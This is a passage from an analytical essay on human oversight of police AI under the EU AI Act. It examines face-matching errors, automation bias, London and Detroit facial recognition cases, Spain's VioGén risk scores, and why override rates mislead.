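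Officers on the street compare a photo with a living person, which is also prone to error. *Passport Officers' Errors in Face Matching* (White, Kemp and colleagues, 2014) found that passport officers in a test accepted 14 per cent of photos that showed someone other than the person in front of them. Some officers were very accurate, but neither long experience nor training explained the difference.

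The specialists in the 2015 study had been selected as well as trained much more intensively, and the experiment could not separate the effects of selection and training. This could explain why the two studies seem to disagree about training. A certificate from a short course is therefore weak evidence of "competence" under Article 14(5). A force would get better evidence by giving its checkers a face-matching test, and could then assign the work to those who do well.

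### How an earlier verdict changes the comparison

These experiments mostly measured people's own judgement, but checkers know what the software has proposed, and the second checker may also know what the first one decided. *Human-algorithm teaming in face recognition* (Howard, Rabbitt and Sirotin, 2020) compared how computer and human verdicts influence people's judgement. In the study, 376 volunteers rated pairs of faces on a seven-point scale, from absolutely certain that the faces belonged to different people to absolutely certain that they belonged to the same person. One group was given a verdict on each pair and told it came from a computer, another was told it came from a human, and a third received no verdict.

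An earlier verdict moved the ratings by a full step, enough to turn "not sure" into "somewhat certain". The volunteers said they trusted people less than computers to identify someone, yet a human's verdict influenced them as much as a computer's. Under the two-person rule, a second officer who knows a colleague's verdict therefore faces the same pressure as one who knows the software's result.

Howard and colleagues also examined how the verdicts influenced the volunteers. A person who compares faces needs to see differences and decide how much resemblance is enough. The word "same" made the volunteers accept less resemblance, and "different" made them demand more. They did not become worse at telling matching pairs from different ones, as they would have if the verdicts had distracted them. Telling a checker to look more carefully might therefore not help much.

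Knowing about the risk may not help much either. *Time Pressure Increases Automation Reliance in a Face Matching Task* (2025) describes an earlier experiment by Fysh and Bindemann in which a fictitious algorithm gave the right answer in 60 per cent of trials, the wrong answer in 20 per cent and no answer in the rest. The researchers told participants to ignore these answers, but participants still followed them. The 2025 study found that people relied on an algorithm more when short of time. Studies of other tasks have found conflicting effects of time pressure, but checking a live alert is much more like a face-matching experiment than like those tasks.

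*Cognitive Bias Affects Perception and Decision-Making in Simulated Facial Recognition Searches* (2025) describes the experiment closest to the burglary search. Participants compared a perpetrator's face with those of three innocent candidates. Each candidate was randomly given a similarity score in one task and a criminal history in the other. Participants thought candidates with high scores looked more like the perpetrator, and they more often chose a candidate who had supposedly committed similar crimes. In the task with scores, 74 per cent picked an innocent person, as did 57 per cent in the task with criminal histories. Some may have assumed that one of the three had to be guilty, but an officer with a candidate list could assume the same.

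Removing people would not solve the problem. According to *Understanding the influence of design-related factors on human–AI teaming* (2026), algorithms now beat most people at matching faces, even people who have the algorithm's help. But good algorithms still make crude errors that a person would notice at once, such as matching a man with a woman. The study suggests sending people only the cases close to the threshold, where more of the algorithm's errors occur. Police in the EU could not do this where Article 14(5) applies, because it requires two people to confirm every match, however high its score.

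### What happened in London and Detroit

Peter Fussey and Daragh Murray of the University of Essex observed six of the Metropolitan Police's live facial recognition trials for a 2019 report and could assess 42 matches. Officers rejected 16 of these at the screen and decided to act on 26. They lost four of the 26 people in the crowd and stopped the other 22, of whom 14 were the wrong person. Even if all 16 rejected matches were false, officers accepted at least 47 per cent of the false matches (14 of 30).

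The software now makes far fewer errors. The Metropolitan Police's 2026 log, which runs to 16 October, records a total of about 4.6 million faces, 2,880 alerts and 1,500 arrests. The force confirmed 17 alerts as false, roughly one for every 270,000 faces. It counted about 50 others as true without confirming them, but even if all of these were false, only a little over 2 per cent of alerts would have been wrong.

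The Metropolitan Police's *Met wins judicial review over use of Live Facial Recognition* (2026) reports that more than three million faces produced 12 false alerts in 2025, none of which led to an arrest. A false alert can still lead to a stop without an arrest. The force issued the statement after a court found that its policy complied with human rights law. It says trained officers review every alert before anyone acts. The totals don't measure how accurately officers do this, because the force does not publish how many false alerts they accepted or how many correct ones they rejected.

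BBC's *'No arrests from false facial recognition alerts'* (2025) reports that eight of ten false alerts over an earlier period of about a year involved Black people. The force called the sample very small and the imbalance not statistically significant. Ten is a small number, but as in *Bridges*, the significance of the result depends on what share of the people who walked past the cameras were Black. If half were, eight or more out of ten would happen by chance about once in 18 times, and if 40 per cent were, about once in 80 times.

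Two other British trials show that the number of false matches is a poor measure of a system's usefulness. In Croydon, south London, cameras on street furniture scanned 470,000 people. *Met Police tout arrests, crime drop from permanent LFR camera pilot* (Biometric Update, 2026) reports one false alert, and *London police to expand live facial recognition use* (SC Media, 2026) reports 173 arrests. *London expands LFR despite weak results from rail trial* (Liang, 2026) reports that railway police scanned slightly more faces, also with one false match, but made no arrests directly from the technology and spent £320,000.

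Much of this would be illegal in the EU. The London log gives "Crime Hotspot" as the reason for nearly every deployment, but Article 5 requires police to look for specific people for one of the permitted purposes. The British figures are therefore more useful for assessing the software than for deciding how a European force should use it.

Wrongful arrests have happened elsewhere and with other kinds of search. According to SC Media, the campaign group Big Brother Watch cites a man whom police wrongly arrested after a facial recognition match. His case does not necessarily contradict the Metropolitan Police's claim, which covers only live alerts in 2025.

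The case of Robert Williams is better documented. *Evaluating bias in forensic evidence* (2025) describes how Detroit police arrested him in 2020 on his front lawn, in front of his wife and daughters, after software had wrongly matched him with a theft suspect. They took his fingerprints and DNA and held him in a detention centre. Kashmir Hill, who first reported the case in *The New York Times*, found that police had put Williams's photo in a line-up and shown it to a security contractor, who picked him out, seemingly confirming the match. The contractor had not seen the theft, only the surveillance video. The software had already picked out Williams as resembling the man in that video, so her choice mostly confirmed the resemblance.

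### What a second checker adds: an invented example

Suppose 100,000 people pass a camera and 20 of them are on the watchlist. The software finds 18 of the 20 and produces 20 false matches. The rate of false matches in this invented example is far higher than in London today, but the numbers make the effect of a second checker easy to see.

Suppose also that a checker accepts 30 per cent of false matches and confirms 85 per cent of true ones. With one checker, police wrongly stop an average of 6 people (20 × 0.3) and correctly identify 15.3 (18 × 0.85). Adding a second checker who has the same error rates and decides independently reduces wrongful stops to 1.8 (6 × 0.3) and correct identifications to 13 (15.3 × 0.85).

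If the second checker sees the first one's verdict and accepts 70 per cent of the false matches the first approved, 4.2 wrongful stops remain.

| Arrangement | Wrongful stops | Correct identifications |
|---|---|---|
| One checker | 6 | 15.3 |
| Two independent checkers | 1.8 | 13 |
| Second checker sees the first verdict | 4.2 | between 13 and 15.3 |

The last figure is a range because a second checker who tends to agree with the first will also confirm more of the true matches. The force pays for two people in both of the lower rows, but it prevents 1.8 wrongful stops instead of 4.2 when the second checker knows the first one's verdict.

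Even checkers who never speak to each other will not reduce wrongful stops to 1.8 in practice, because some false matches are harder to spot than others. For example, 10 of the 20 false matches might be near-doubles, which each checker accepts 55 per cent of the time, while each accepts only 5 per cent of the other 10. The average would still be 30 per cent, but two checkers would leave about 3 wrongful stops, almost all involving near-doubles. This fits a study by Dowsett and colleagues, cited by Howard and colleagues. Working together helped pairs match faces, but they did no better than their best member or fell short of what independent errors would predict.

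The calculation also shows how a government might defend the exception for police. At the same invented acceptance rates, a second independent check of London's roughly 2,860 true and 17 false alerts in 2026 would prevent three or four wrongful stops but lose about 365 correct identifications. The result depends heavily on how often checkers reject true matches. If each checker confirmed 99 per cent of them, the loss would be about 28. A force that wanted an exemption for live alerts should therefore have to measure its checkers' rejection rate first.

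The argument is much weaker for candidate lists. If the software returns eight faces for the burglar, at least seven belong to innocent people, assuming nobody appears twice. A colleague also has time to look, and the force can send a disputed match to a specialist examiner without losing track of a suspect.

### What "separately" must mean

The Act does not define "separately". On the loosest reading, an officer could ask a colleague, "I've got him, can you confirm?", and the log would show two verifications. The second checker would then be working under the conditions in the table's last row, which is hard to reconcile with Article 14(2)'s aim of minimising risk. Skitka's flight simulator experiment gives another reason for caution, since students who worked in pairs followed as many wrong instructions as those who worked alone.

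The two-person rule works only if both people compare the images and record a finding before either learns what the other thinks. They should also decide before they see the similarity score or the candidate's criminal record. If the second checker in a later search receives only the still and one photograph, they can tell whom the first checker chose. The force should send the full list of candidates in a new order, without marking the first choice, and include "none of these" as an answer.

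Independent checking is harder with live alerts. An officer who receives a photo of a passer-by already knows that the software has proposed a match, so no checker can be fully independent of it. But the system can send the alert to a colleague at a screen and an officer on the street at the same time, and hide each one's answer from the other until both have replied. That would take little longer than a single check. If the colleague decides first and then radios the officer to stop "the match in the red coat", the officer's comparison of the faces is no longer a separate check.

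The force also has to respect a checker's refusal to confirm a match. Article 14(5) requires confirmation by "at least two" people, and an investigator could keep asking colleagues until two agree. If each colleague accepts 30 per cent of false matches and the investigator may ask up to four, two of them will confirm a false match 35 per cent of the time. In the invented example, that means 7 wrongful stops, one more than with a single checker. The log therefore needs to record every refusal, both confirmations and what each person could see when they decided.

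## How officers use risk scores

A risk score is harder to check than a face match because it predicts something that has not happened yet. Someone checking a face match can look at both faces, and a fingerprint may soon show whether the match was correct. Suppose a woman tells police that her former partner has threatened to kill her, and the software rates her risk as low. The officer who accepts or changes that rating has no right answer to compare it with. If the man attacks her four months later, the officer may never hear about the attack.

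The officer's decision also affects whether the predicted violence happens. Suppose software rates 100 women as high-risk, and former partners would attack 40 of them if police did nothing. Officers protect these women and prevent 30 of the attacks, so police record only 10. Among 100 women with low ratings and little protection, police record 12 attacks. The software correctly identified which group was in more danger, but its high ratings look like false alarms in the records. An officer who learned from these records would distrust the ratings that led police to prevent the most attacks.

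### How VioGén produces a rating

Since 2007, Spain has used VioGén, a national system for assessing and protecting women who report violence by a current or former partner. Catalonia and the Basque Country have their own arrangements. The current rules, in the Ministerio del Interior's *Instrucción 1/2025* (2025), took effect on 30 June 2025. By January 2025, when the ministry signed them, police had made more than 7.1 million assessments of over 831,500 women.

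An officer, never the victim, fills in the VioGén form after gathering information from her and, where possible, from the suspect, witnesses and documents. For each risk indicator, the officer enters "yes", "no" or "don't know". The 2019 form has 35 indicators, according to *The External Audit of the VioGén System* (2022) by Eticas, an organisation that audits algorithms. VioGén's designers have linked homicide to factors including death threats, weapons, extreme jealousy and the woman's fear that the man may kill her.

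The software adds up the weights of the indicators that are present and converts the total into a risk level. In a version that the designers built and tested on 3,907 cases from 2015, a total of 21.8 meant low risk and 21.9 meant medium. The psychologist in charge of the system told AlgorithmWatch that indicators more closely related to repeat violence weigh more, but declined to disclose the exact formula (*In Spain, the VioGén algorithm attempts to forecast gender violence*).

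| Level | Share of active cases, 2021 | Routine reassessment under the 2025 rules |
|---|---|---|
| No risk detected | 45.30% | Level abolished |
| Low | 41.82% | Within 60 days with court measures in force, otherwise 90 |
| Medium | 12.02% | Within 30 days |
| High | 0.83% | Within 7 days |
| Extreme | 0.02% | Within 72 hours |

Each level comes with mandatory police protection measures. According to Eticas, the designers considered police resources when setting the thresholds, so a low rating partly reflects how many women the police can protect. Eticas goes further and claims that VioGén gives only as many extreme scores as police resources allow. Eticas's own figures don't suggest a fixed quota, since the share of active cases rated medium or higher rose from about 6 per cent in 2015 to 13 per cent in 2021, and the number of active cases also grew.

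VioGén may not be an AI system under the Act, which covers only systems that infer how to produce their outputs. The ministry stresses that VioGén uses no machine learning and that its thresholds do not change as it operates. But its weights come from a statistical analysis of past cases, so it might still count as an AI system, in which case it would be high-risk under point 6(a). Either way, it is one of the longest-running examples of officers working with a risk score.

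### What officers can change, and how often they do

Officers may raise the risk level if they have evidence the form does not capture and think the woman needs more protection, but they cannot lower it. The 2025 rules nonetheless describe the officer as taking the final decision, "in agreement or disagreement" with the system.

The best-known figure on human oversight of VioGén is that officers leave the rating unchanged in 95 per cent of cases. Eticas and AlgorithmWatch both trace it to a 2014 study, which predates the 2019 and 2025 changes. The Star's *An algorithm told police she was safe then her husband killed her* (2024), a reprint of a *New York Times* investigation, attributes a figure of about 95 per cent to Spanish officials, who may have been repeating the 2014 result.

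Eticas concludes from this figure that VioGén is in practice an automated system with minimal human oversight. That may be right, but the figure alone can't prove it, because it doesn't show whether officers change the ratings that are wrong. Suppose the software rates the risk too low for 60 of every 1,000 women, and officers raise 50 of the 1,000 ratings, leaving 95 per cent unchanged. If all 50 are among the 60, the officers have corrected most of the errors. If they choose the 50 at random, they correct about three.

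The one-way rule also makes agreement look more common than it is, because the 95 per cent includes every officer who thought a rating was too high. Others may have influenced the rating while filling in the form. An officer who is worried about a woman can record a borderline remark as a death threat, and one who doubts her can leave the box at "no". The software then produces the level the officer expected, so there is no need to override it.

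Raising a risk level also creates work. Moving a case from medium to high requires more protection measures and a reassessment every week instead of every month. If the officer cannot arrange all the measures, they must alert someone with the authority to assign more staff and record the problem in VioGén. An officer on an understaffed unit could therefore disagree with a low rating and still leave it unchanged. Eticas cites a report that officers relied more on the automatic rating when the pandemic increased their workload. This could reflect automation bias, but it is equally consistent with officers leaving ratings they disagreed with unchanged because of the extra work.

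### Women killed after a low rating

The Star reports that current or former partners have killed at least 247 women since 2007 after a VioGén assessment. In a judicial review of 98 of these homicides, 55 of the women (56 per cent) had a negligible or low rating. In 2021, 87 per cent of active cases had one of those ratings. The comparison is rough because the homicides happened in different years, but the lower share among the women in the review suggests that the software did identify some of the danger. Most of the women in the review still had one of the lower ratings because so many more women are rated at those levels.

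No form could reliably pick out the few victims of homicide. In 2019 the ministry added a second scale to predict homicide, and VioGén now flags potentially lethal cases to judges and prosecutors. In the developers' study, the scale detected 84 per cent of homicides and correctly left 60 per cent of other cases unflagged. About one in ten cases in that study must have been a homicide, judging by the share of flagged cases that were. Homicides are far rarer in practice. Eticas counts 21 homicides and 70,723 police reports in the first half of 2021. At the same rates, the scale would flag about 18 of the women killed and 28,000 other cases, or one homicide for every 1,600 flags. This estimate is generous to the scale, because some of the 21 women had probably never gone to the police.

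Less extreme violence is more common but harder to count. According to the ministry's figures in The Star, 8 per cent of women rated at negligible risk and 14 per cent of those rated low reported further harm. Both figures exclude women who did not go back to the police. Martinez, Garcia and colleagues suspect that underreporting hides repeat violence against women born abroad. These women seem to suffer less of it after a first report, yet between 2015 and 2021 they were over-represented among women killed by partners they had already reported. If they report less often, a form based on reported violence will underestimate their risk, and an officer will not find the error by checking the form against police records.

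The answers on the form may also be wrong. In one Spanish murder case, Civil Guard officers left out facts that would have led to a much higher risk rating. The prosecutor opposed a protection order, the judge refused it, and the woman's husband killed her. A power to override the rating would have helped little, because the officers who could have used it had overlooked those facts.

Eticas interviewed 31 women who had been through the process, and more than 80 per cent described problems with the questionnaire. Some had answered it in shock, right after an assault. About a third did not know their risk level. Eticas found the women through a survivors' network and does not claim that they are representative, but their accounts show how errors can enter the form before there is a score to check.

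Eticas's statistical findings are weaker. It examined 126 homicides from 2009 to 2019 in which the woman had already reported the man, and treated the 71 without a protection order as cases that VioGén had missed. But judges grant these orders, as Eticas acknowledges, and the data contained no VioGén scores. Eticas also relied on protection orders to claim that VioGén gave lower scores to women without children. Of the women killed, 6 of the 21 without children had an order, compared with 48 of the 100 with children. This difference is a reason to examine VioGén's scores, but it doesn't establish that they were lower for women without children.

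### What changed in 2025

The government announced the overhaul after officials faced questions about the system's effectiveness, according to The Star's *Spain overhauls domestic violence system after criticism* (2025). The most visible change was to abolish the "no risk detected" level, which had covered almost half of active cases. The ministry acknowledged that some women rated at that level had later suffered serious assaults. Women who would have received that rating now start at "low", which is less likely to persuade an officer, or the woman herself, that she is safe.

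The new rules also introduced "supervised" cases, in which police continue certain checks for a time before closing a complex case. Officers must tell each woman her level and the main indicators behind it, which lets her point out a mistake. Under the rules, officers can correct the first assessment for up to 72 hours and should try to give fewer "don't know" answers. These steps could improve the form more than another warning about automation bias would, because they give officers new information.

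Police can now wait longer to reassess some low-risk cases. Under the earlier rules, as Eticas describes them, they reassessed all low-risk cases within 60 days, but the limit is now 90 days for those without court measures. As before, officers can raise a risk rating but not lower it.

Criticism continued in October 2026, when the Madrid region requested an urgent review because only 1 per cent of active cases were rated high or extreme (López Quiroga, 2026, *Madrid pide revisar VioGén y sus algoritmos*). The share was about as low in 2021, and it alone can't show whether the ratings are wrong. The workload has grown, with 111,166 active and supervised cases (Baena, 2026, *En España hay 111.166 casos activos y supervisados de víctimas de violencia*), compared with about 69,000 active cases in 2021.

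Outsiders may soon know more about the system's technical faults. *Interior se ve obligado a revelar los fallos del sistema* (Sánchez, 2026) reports that Spain's transparency council gave the ministry ten days to disclose the incidents recorded in the old and new versions. RTVE's *Maslaska defiende que la violencia machista es una "realidad* (2026) reports that on 1 December the acting interior minister announced a new assessment with indicators such as digital harassment and economic control. The assessment follows an analysis of dozens of murders and attempted murders, but the next government will have to introduce it, according to *El Gobierno ultima nuevos factores de riesgo para VioGén* (Borraz, 2026).

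### Do officers follow the score or their own opinion?

VioGén's figures don't record what officers thought before they saw the rating. Experiments can measure this, and several suggest that people defer to software less than the 95 per cent figure implies.

In *'Just Like I Thought'*, Selten, Robeer and Grimmelikhuijsen (2023) gave Dutch police officers recommendations from a realistic mock-up of a predictive policing system. They varied whether a recommendation matched the officers' intuitive professional judgement and whether it came with an explanation. Officers trusted and followed the recommendations that matched their judgement, and explanations had no effect on their trust.

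This is reassuring if the software is wrong and the officer is right, but if the officer's intuition is prejudiced, even a fair system will fail to correct it. It also makes agreement harder to interpret. An officer who accepts a low rating after independently reaching the same conclusion has not deferred to the software, though the rating may have made the officer more confident.

Alon-Barkat and Busuioc (2023), in *Human–AI Interactions in Public Sector Decision Making*, tested for selective adherence, the tendency to follow advice more readily when it fits a stereotype. They ran three experiments in the Netherlands, with 605, 904 and 1,345 participants. None showed automation bias, which would have meant following an algorithm's prediction more than the same prediction from a human expert. In the second experiment, participants followed advice more often when it matched a stereotype, whether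 it came from an algorithm or a person.

The third experiment used civil servants and did not find selective adherence. It took place shortly after the Dutch childcare benefits scandal, in which authorities had relied on a discriminatory algorithm. The researchers suggest that the scandal had made officials more alert to discrimination, which is plausible, but the experiment did not test this. The study is therefore better evidence of selective adherence among the public than among officials. It also does not rule out excessive trust in algorithms, since people may trust a human expert too much as well.

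Green and Chen (2019), in *Disparate Interactions*, found that people responded to risk scores differently depending on the defendant's race. More than 500 online workers in the United States predicted whether defendants would fail to appear in court or be arrested again before trial. Those who saw a risk score made less accurate predictions than the score alone, and they were poor judges of both their own accuracy and the score's. Seeing the score led them to raise their risk estimates more for black defendants and lower them more for white defendants. A test of the software alone would have missed this effect. The participants were not judges or police officers, so the size of the effect may differ in practice.

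*Algorithmic Risk Assessment in the Hands of Humans* (Stevenson and Doleac, 2024) examines real sentencing decisions by Virginia judges after the state introduced risk scores. The scores influenced sentences, but judges often departed from the accompanying recommendations. The study found no clear gain in public safety or fall in imprisonment. Judges were especially lenient with young defendants, who tend to have high scores because young people reoffend more often.

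Courts have long treated youth as a reason for a milder sentence, since young people may be less to blame for what they did, so it would be a mistake to count these departures as errors of prediction. In the researchers' simulations, strict adherence to the recommendations would have reduced imprisonment but lengthened young people's sentences. An officer who departs from a score may likewise be pursuing a legitimate aim that the score doesn't reflect, or may be prejudiced, and the number of overrides doesn't show which.

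### Weighing the two accounts

Officers who defer too much repeat the software's errors, while those who follow scores selectively correct only the errors that conflict with their own beliefs. In the case of the woman with the low rating, a deferential officer accepts the rating despite having doubts. An officer who follows scores selectively raises it after finding her convincing, but keeps it after deciding that she is exaggerating.

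The experiments with officials favour the selective account, while the VioGén figure is compatible with both accounts. Both may also be true of the same officer on different days. An officer with a strong opinion about a case can compare the rating with it, but one who has met the woman for twenty minutes at the end of a shift may have no firm opinion and rely on the rating instead. This is an inference, but it would explain why people resist advice in an experiment that gives them a clear intuition, yet rarely change a rating at work.

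The score can also influence a case after the officer has finished, because VioGén sends the initial result to the judge and prosecutor. In the Basque Country, where police use a separate 20-question tool, AlgorithmWatch's *Basque Country* describes judges who must weigh their own view of the risk against the police rating. If a judge treats the rating as the officer's independent opinion, but the officer took it from the software, the case has had less human review than it seems. The Gabinete de Coordinación y Estudios' *Guía de procedimiento de la valoración policial del riesgo 2020* (2020), the ministry's guide for officers, warns that the assessment is a probabilistic aid and does not prove the reported facts.

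### Training, overrides and reasons

The two accounts imply different training. Officers who defer to scores need to practise on cases where the rating is wrong and learn what the form leaves out. Officers who follow scores selectively need to test their own assumptions, for example by assessing two case files that differ only in the woman's nationality. Training that only encourages scepticism could make selective use worse, because it gives officers a respectable reason to reject scores they dislike.

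The right to override a score is harder to design. VioGén lets officers raise a risk rating but not lower it, which gives them only part of the power that Article 14(4)(d) requires. The ministry could argue that this restriction is "appropriate and proportionate" because a mistaken reduction could lead to a woman's death. The selective account of how officers use scores supports this argument, since the ban on reductions stops an officer who disbelieves a woman from removing her protection. But the ban does not help women whose ratings were too low from the start, and protecting some women unnecessarily leaves fewer officers to protect others.

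The same reasoning supports the opposite rule for a reoffending score. Raising the score can put a suspect in detention, so a force worried about prejudice might let officers freely treat a suspect as less dangerous than the score suggests, but require a second opinion before they treat him as more dangerous. If the bigger problem is that officers defer to the score, the force should make sure that disagreeing in either direction doesn't take much more effort than agreeing.

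The 2025 rules let officers add observations when they change a rating. If the deference account is right, a force also needs reasons from officers who accept the rating, because a blank field could mean agreement or inattention. If the selective account is right, written reasons are not enough, because an officer can find a respectable justification for a decision based on a stereotype. The force would also need to compare what officers wrote about similar women from different groups.

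Officers could record their own estimate of the risk after completing the form but before the software shows its rating. If an officer entered "high" but then kept the software's rating of "low", a supervisor could ask why. The officer might have trusted the software, received new information or known that too few officers were available to protect the victim, and the force would have to respond differently to each reason.

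## What makes oversight effective and how to test it

If officers recorded their own estimates, a force could see when its software changes their minds, but not whether their checks protect anyone. To find that out, the force needs a definition of effective oversight, which the Act does not give. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) judges effectiveness by how far oversight reduces the likelihood and severity of harm from the system. This fits the aim of minimising risk in Article 14(2). By this standard, a force can have a trained overseer, a stop button and complete logs, and still have ineffective oversight.

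Gaube and colleagues describe three increasingly demanding ways that oversight can reduce harm. In a handover, a person takes over when the software fails or reaches the limits of its competence. In error detection, the person also notices wrong outputs that look normal. In synergy, the person and the software together do better than either would alone. Article 14(4) clearly covers error detection, since overseers must be able to detect anomalies and override outputs, but it does not require synergy. Synergy would be a hard standard for police forces to meet, because combinations of people and AI have on average done worse than the better of the two alone.

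### Four conditions, at three in the morning

A custody officer nine hours into a night shift has to decide whether to release a 19-year-old arrested for stealing tools from a van or hold him in a cell until the court opens. The force's software wrongly rates his risk of reoffending as high because it has counted two dropped charges as convictions.

*On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* (Sterz, Hermanns et al., 2024) argues that effective oversight requires only four things: causal power, epistemic access, self-control and fitting intentions.

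The officer has causal power if a decision to release the man would get him released. Sterz and colleagues contrast this with "pseudo-options", such as a stop button that does not work. The officer would have only a pseudo-option if the case system discarded any correction and sent the original score to a prosecutor who always followed it. An officer who has to phone an inspector asleep at home before releasing someone with a high score still has causal power, but using it is unpleasant.

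Epistemic access means being able to recognise the risk and knowing what to do about it. The officer must be able to see which entries produced the score and must know that dropped charges can appear as convictions, but need not understand the algorithm. Sterz and colleagues point out that Article 14(4) mentions the system's output but not its input. Here, the officer could find the error only in the input.

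Self-control is the ability to choose any available course of action and carry it out. Severe sleep deprivation can remove it, as can work dull enough to make a normal person's mind wander. A tired officer may still have self-control but read a person's record twice without taking it in. Sterz and colleagues treat effectiveness as a matter of degree, so the same officer could be an adequate overseer at the start of a shift and an inadequate one nine hours later.

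The officer has fitting intentions if they want to reduce the risks while giving proper weight to other people's interests. Open prejudice would violate this condition, and so might an ordinary wish to avoid trouble. If the man steals again that night, colleagues may ask why the officer released him despite a high score, whereas probably nobody will know if the officer detains him needlessly. Sterz and colleagues also warn of role conflicts when the same person oversees the system and uses it to make decisions, as custody officers usually do.

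The law addresses the first two conditions fairly well, through the abilities listed in Article 14(4) and the competence, training and authority required by Article 26(2). It barely addresses intentions. *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (2025) suggests that motivating and satisfying work could make good intentions more likely, though it would not stop someone determined to do harm.

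Sterz and colleagues argue that anyone who meets the first three conditions is morally responsible for the result. But if the screen hides the dropped charges and the officer has no other way to learn of them, the officer is not responsible for missing them. People seem to sense this. *Don't blame me* (2026) found in an experiment on overseeing a drone that participants without a meaningful choice felt less knowledgeable and saw a weaker causal link between themselves and the crash than participants with a meaningful choice.

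The four conditions come from a conceptual analysis, and Sterz and colleagues leave open how much of each is enough. The conditions are most useful for working out why oversight failed. A police force cannot use them to prove that its oversight works, because an officer who seems to meet all four may still miss most of the system's errors.

### Green's case against relying on oversight

Green (2021), in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms*, doubts that better conditions would be enough. Green examined 41 laws, guidelines and other policy documents from around the world. Twenty restricted "solely" automated decisions, fourteen stressed human discretion and seven called for "meaningful" human input. The argument has four steps:

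1. These policies let governments use risky algorithms as long as a person oversees them.
2. People cannot reliably provide the oversight that the policies expect.
3. The policies therefore make flawed tools seem safe and legitimate without fixing them.
4. When a tool causes harm, its vendor and the agency's leaders can blame the front-line staff who were supposed to oversee it.

The first step describes the AI Act poorly. Green was writing about the 2021 proposal, but even there oversight was one requirement among several. The Act bans some police tools and requires providers of the others to manage risks, use suitable data and achieve an appropriate level of accuracy. A provider that fails to do so cannot make its tool lawful by relying on the custody officer's oversight. Overseers must still deal with the risks that remain, but Articles 14 and 26 do not expressly require anyone to test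 beforehand whether they can.

Green has the most evidence for the second step, including many of the findings on automation bias. In several American jurisdictions, judges often overrode recommendations to release defendants, which led to more detention. Green also gives a structural reason for pessimism. Governments adopt algorithms because they predict better than people, then ask those same people to check the predictions, which is harder than making them.

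Still, "cannot reliably" is too sweeping. Green acknowledges that child welfare staff in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, overrode many of an algorithm's errors. The London facial recognition trials are also less one-sided than Green suggests. Green reports that officers judged matches to be correct at three times the true rate, a figure that seems to compare the 26 matches they accepted with the 8 that proved right. But the same officers rejected 16 others, so they did filter the matches, though poorly. Specialist examiners also did much better than passport officers at comparing faces, and combinations of people and AI outperformed either alone when the people were better than the AI to begin with.

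The evidence therefore supports a narrower claim, that people oversee software badly unless they have information it lacks or are better at the task. The custody officer is unlikely to predict reoffending better than a well-built model, but an officer who can open the criminal record may well spot that a conviction in the software's data never happened.

Wilson, Swana and colleagues (2026), in *Humanwashing*, infer from research on human-AI combinations that better models may lead to worse outcomes. The research does not establish this, because it compares the combination with whichever of the two did better alone. An officer with a new model could do worse than that model alone but still better than the same officer with the old one. The paper offers sounder practical advice when it recommends asking what effect a "human in the loop" is supposed to have and what evidence there is for that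 effect.

For the third step, Green's best example is *State v. Loomis*, in which the Wisconsin Supreme Court allowed judges to use COMPAS, a commercial reoffending score, in sentencing because they kept their discretion. The court upheld Loomis's sentence because the trial court would have imposed the same one without the score. Green finds this reasoning circular, since a score that cannot change any sentence cannot improve sentencing and is therefore useless. The case shows that the promise of human judgement can help a contested tool withstand a legal challenge. Officials use the same defence in Green's other examples, such as when the Austrian employment service called its algorithm a "second opinion", but these examples don't show that the tools would have been abandoned without it.

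Blame shifted to front-line staff after the wrongful arrest of Robert Williams in Detroit. The companies behind the software blamed the operators, and the police chief blamed "sloppy, sloppy investigative work" and said that facial recognition had not failed. But by the chief's own account, the system was wrong 96 per cent of the time. That figure may partly reflect searches that return long lists of candidates, but leaders who knew it also knew how much depended on the investigators. This single case is not evidence of how common such blame-shifting is. In the EU, Article 26 requires the force to provide capable and supported overseers. Officers who are disciplined can cite that duty in their defence, although it does not prevent the force from disciplining them.

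Green would replace reliance on individual overseers with institutional oversight. An agency would first have to justify using the algorithm and show that the planned human checks work. The public or an elected body would then have to approve. Green would ban some uses, including police facial recognition, however well people oversaw them. Experiments on overseers cannot settle whether such a ban is right, because that is a judgement about what police should be allowed to do.

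A related reply to Green is to accept that people fail and design the institution to distrust both the officer and the software. Democracies limit officials' power in a similar way, through fixed terms, separation of powers and courts. In a police force, an analyst who does not report to the custody unit could review a sample of decisions each month, and a compliance officer could check whether anyone acted on the results. Gaube and colleagues likewise recommend separate layers of oversight for individual outputs, patterns across cases and legal compliance.

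Extra layers do not guarantee effective oversight. When Gaube and colleagues applied their framework to a hiring system with two overseers, they found a risk that responsibility would become diffuse. A custody officer may be less careful if an analyst will review the case later, and that review will come only after the 19-year-old has spent the night in a cell.

### Why the override rate misleads

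As with VioGén, the rate at which people overrule the software does not by itself show whether they change the right outputs. Forces and regulators often look at this rate first, and Green notes that British and EU data protection authorities have warned that decisions may count as solely automated if people agree with an algorithm too often. A force could satisfy such a test by overriding outputs at random.

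If 50 of 1,000 outputs are wrong, an overseer who overrides exactly those 50 has an override rate of 5 per cent. An overseer who overrides 50 outputs at random has the same rate but catches only about 2.5 of the errors. The two overseers differ in their hit rate, which is the share of wrong outputs they override, and their false alarm rate, which is the share of correct outputs they override. The last column of the table assumes that overriding a wrong output corrects it and that overriding a correct one creates a new error.

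| Overseer | Override rate | Hit rate | False alarm rate | Wrong results afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accepts everything | 0% | 0% | 0% | 50 |
| Overrides exactly the 50 wrong outputs | 5% | 100% | 0% | 0 |
| Overrides 50 outputs at random | 5% | 5% | 5% | 95 |
| Overrides 40 wrong and 95 correct outputs | 13.5% | 80% | 10% | 105 |

The last overseer catches 80 per cent of errors but still leaves more wrong results than someone who accepts every output. Correct outputs outnumber wrong ones by 19 to 1, so even a modest false alarm rate introduces many new errors. This overseer would reduce the total number of errors only if the false alarm rate were below about 4.2 per cent (80 ÷ 19).

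Whether 105 wrong results are worse than 50 depends on the kind of error. If the 40 caught errors were low danger ratings for women at serious risk, and the 95 new ones gave women more protection than they needed, the overseer probably did more good than harm. If the 95 new errors kept people in cells, the overseer may have done more harm than good. A force should therefore calculate both rates separately for scores that are too high and scores that are too low.

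Gaube and colleagues treat monitoring as a signal detection task, like listening for a faint tone in noise. Psychologists separate people's ability to distinguish signal from noise from their readiness to report a signal. They often measure the ability with d′ = z(hit rate) − z(false alarm rate), where z converts a proportion into standard deviations on a normal curve. The overseer in the last row scores about 2.1 (0.84 + 1.28), and the one who picks at random scores zero. Training officers to find dropped charges in a record should increase d′, while training that only makes them more suspicious raises both rates and may leave d′ unchanged.

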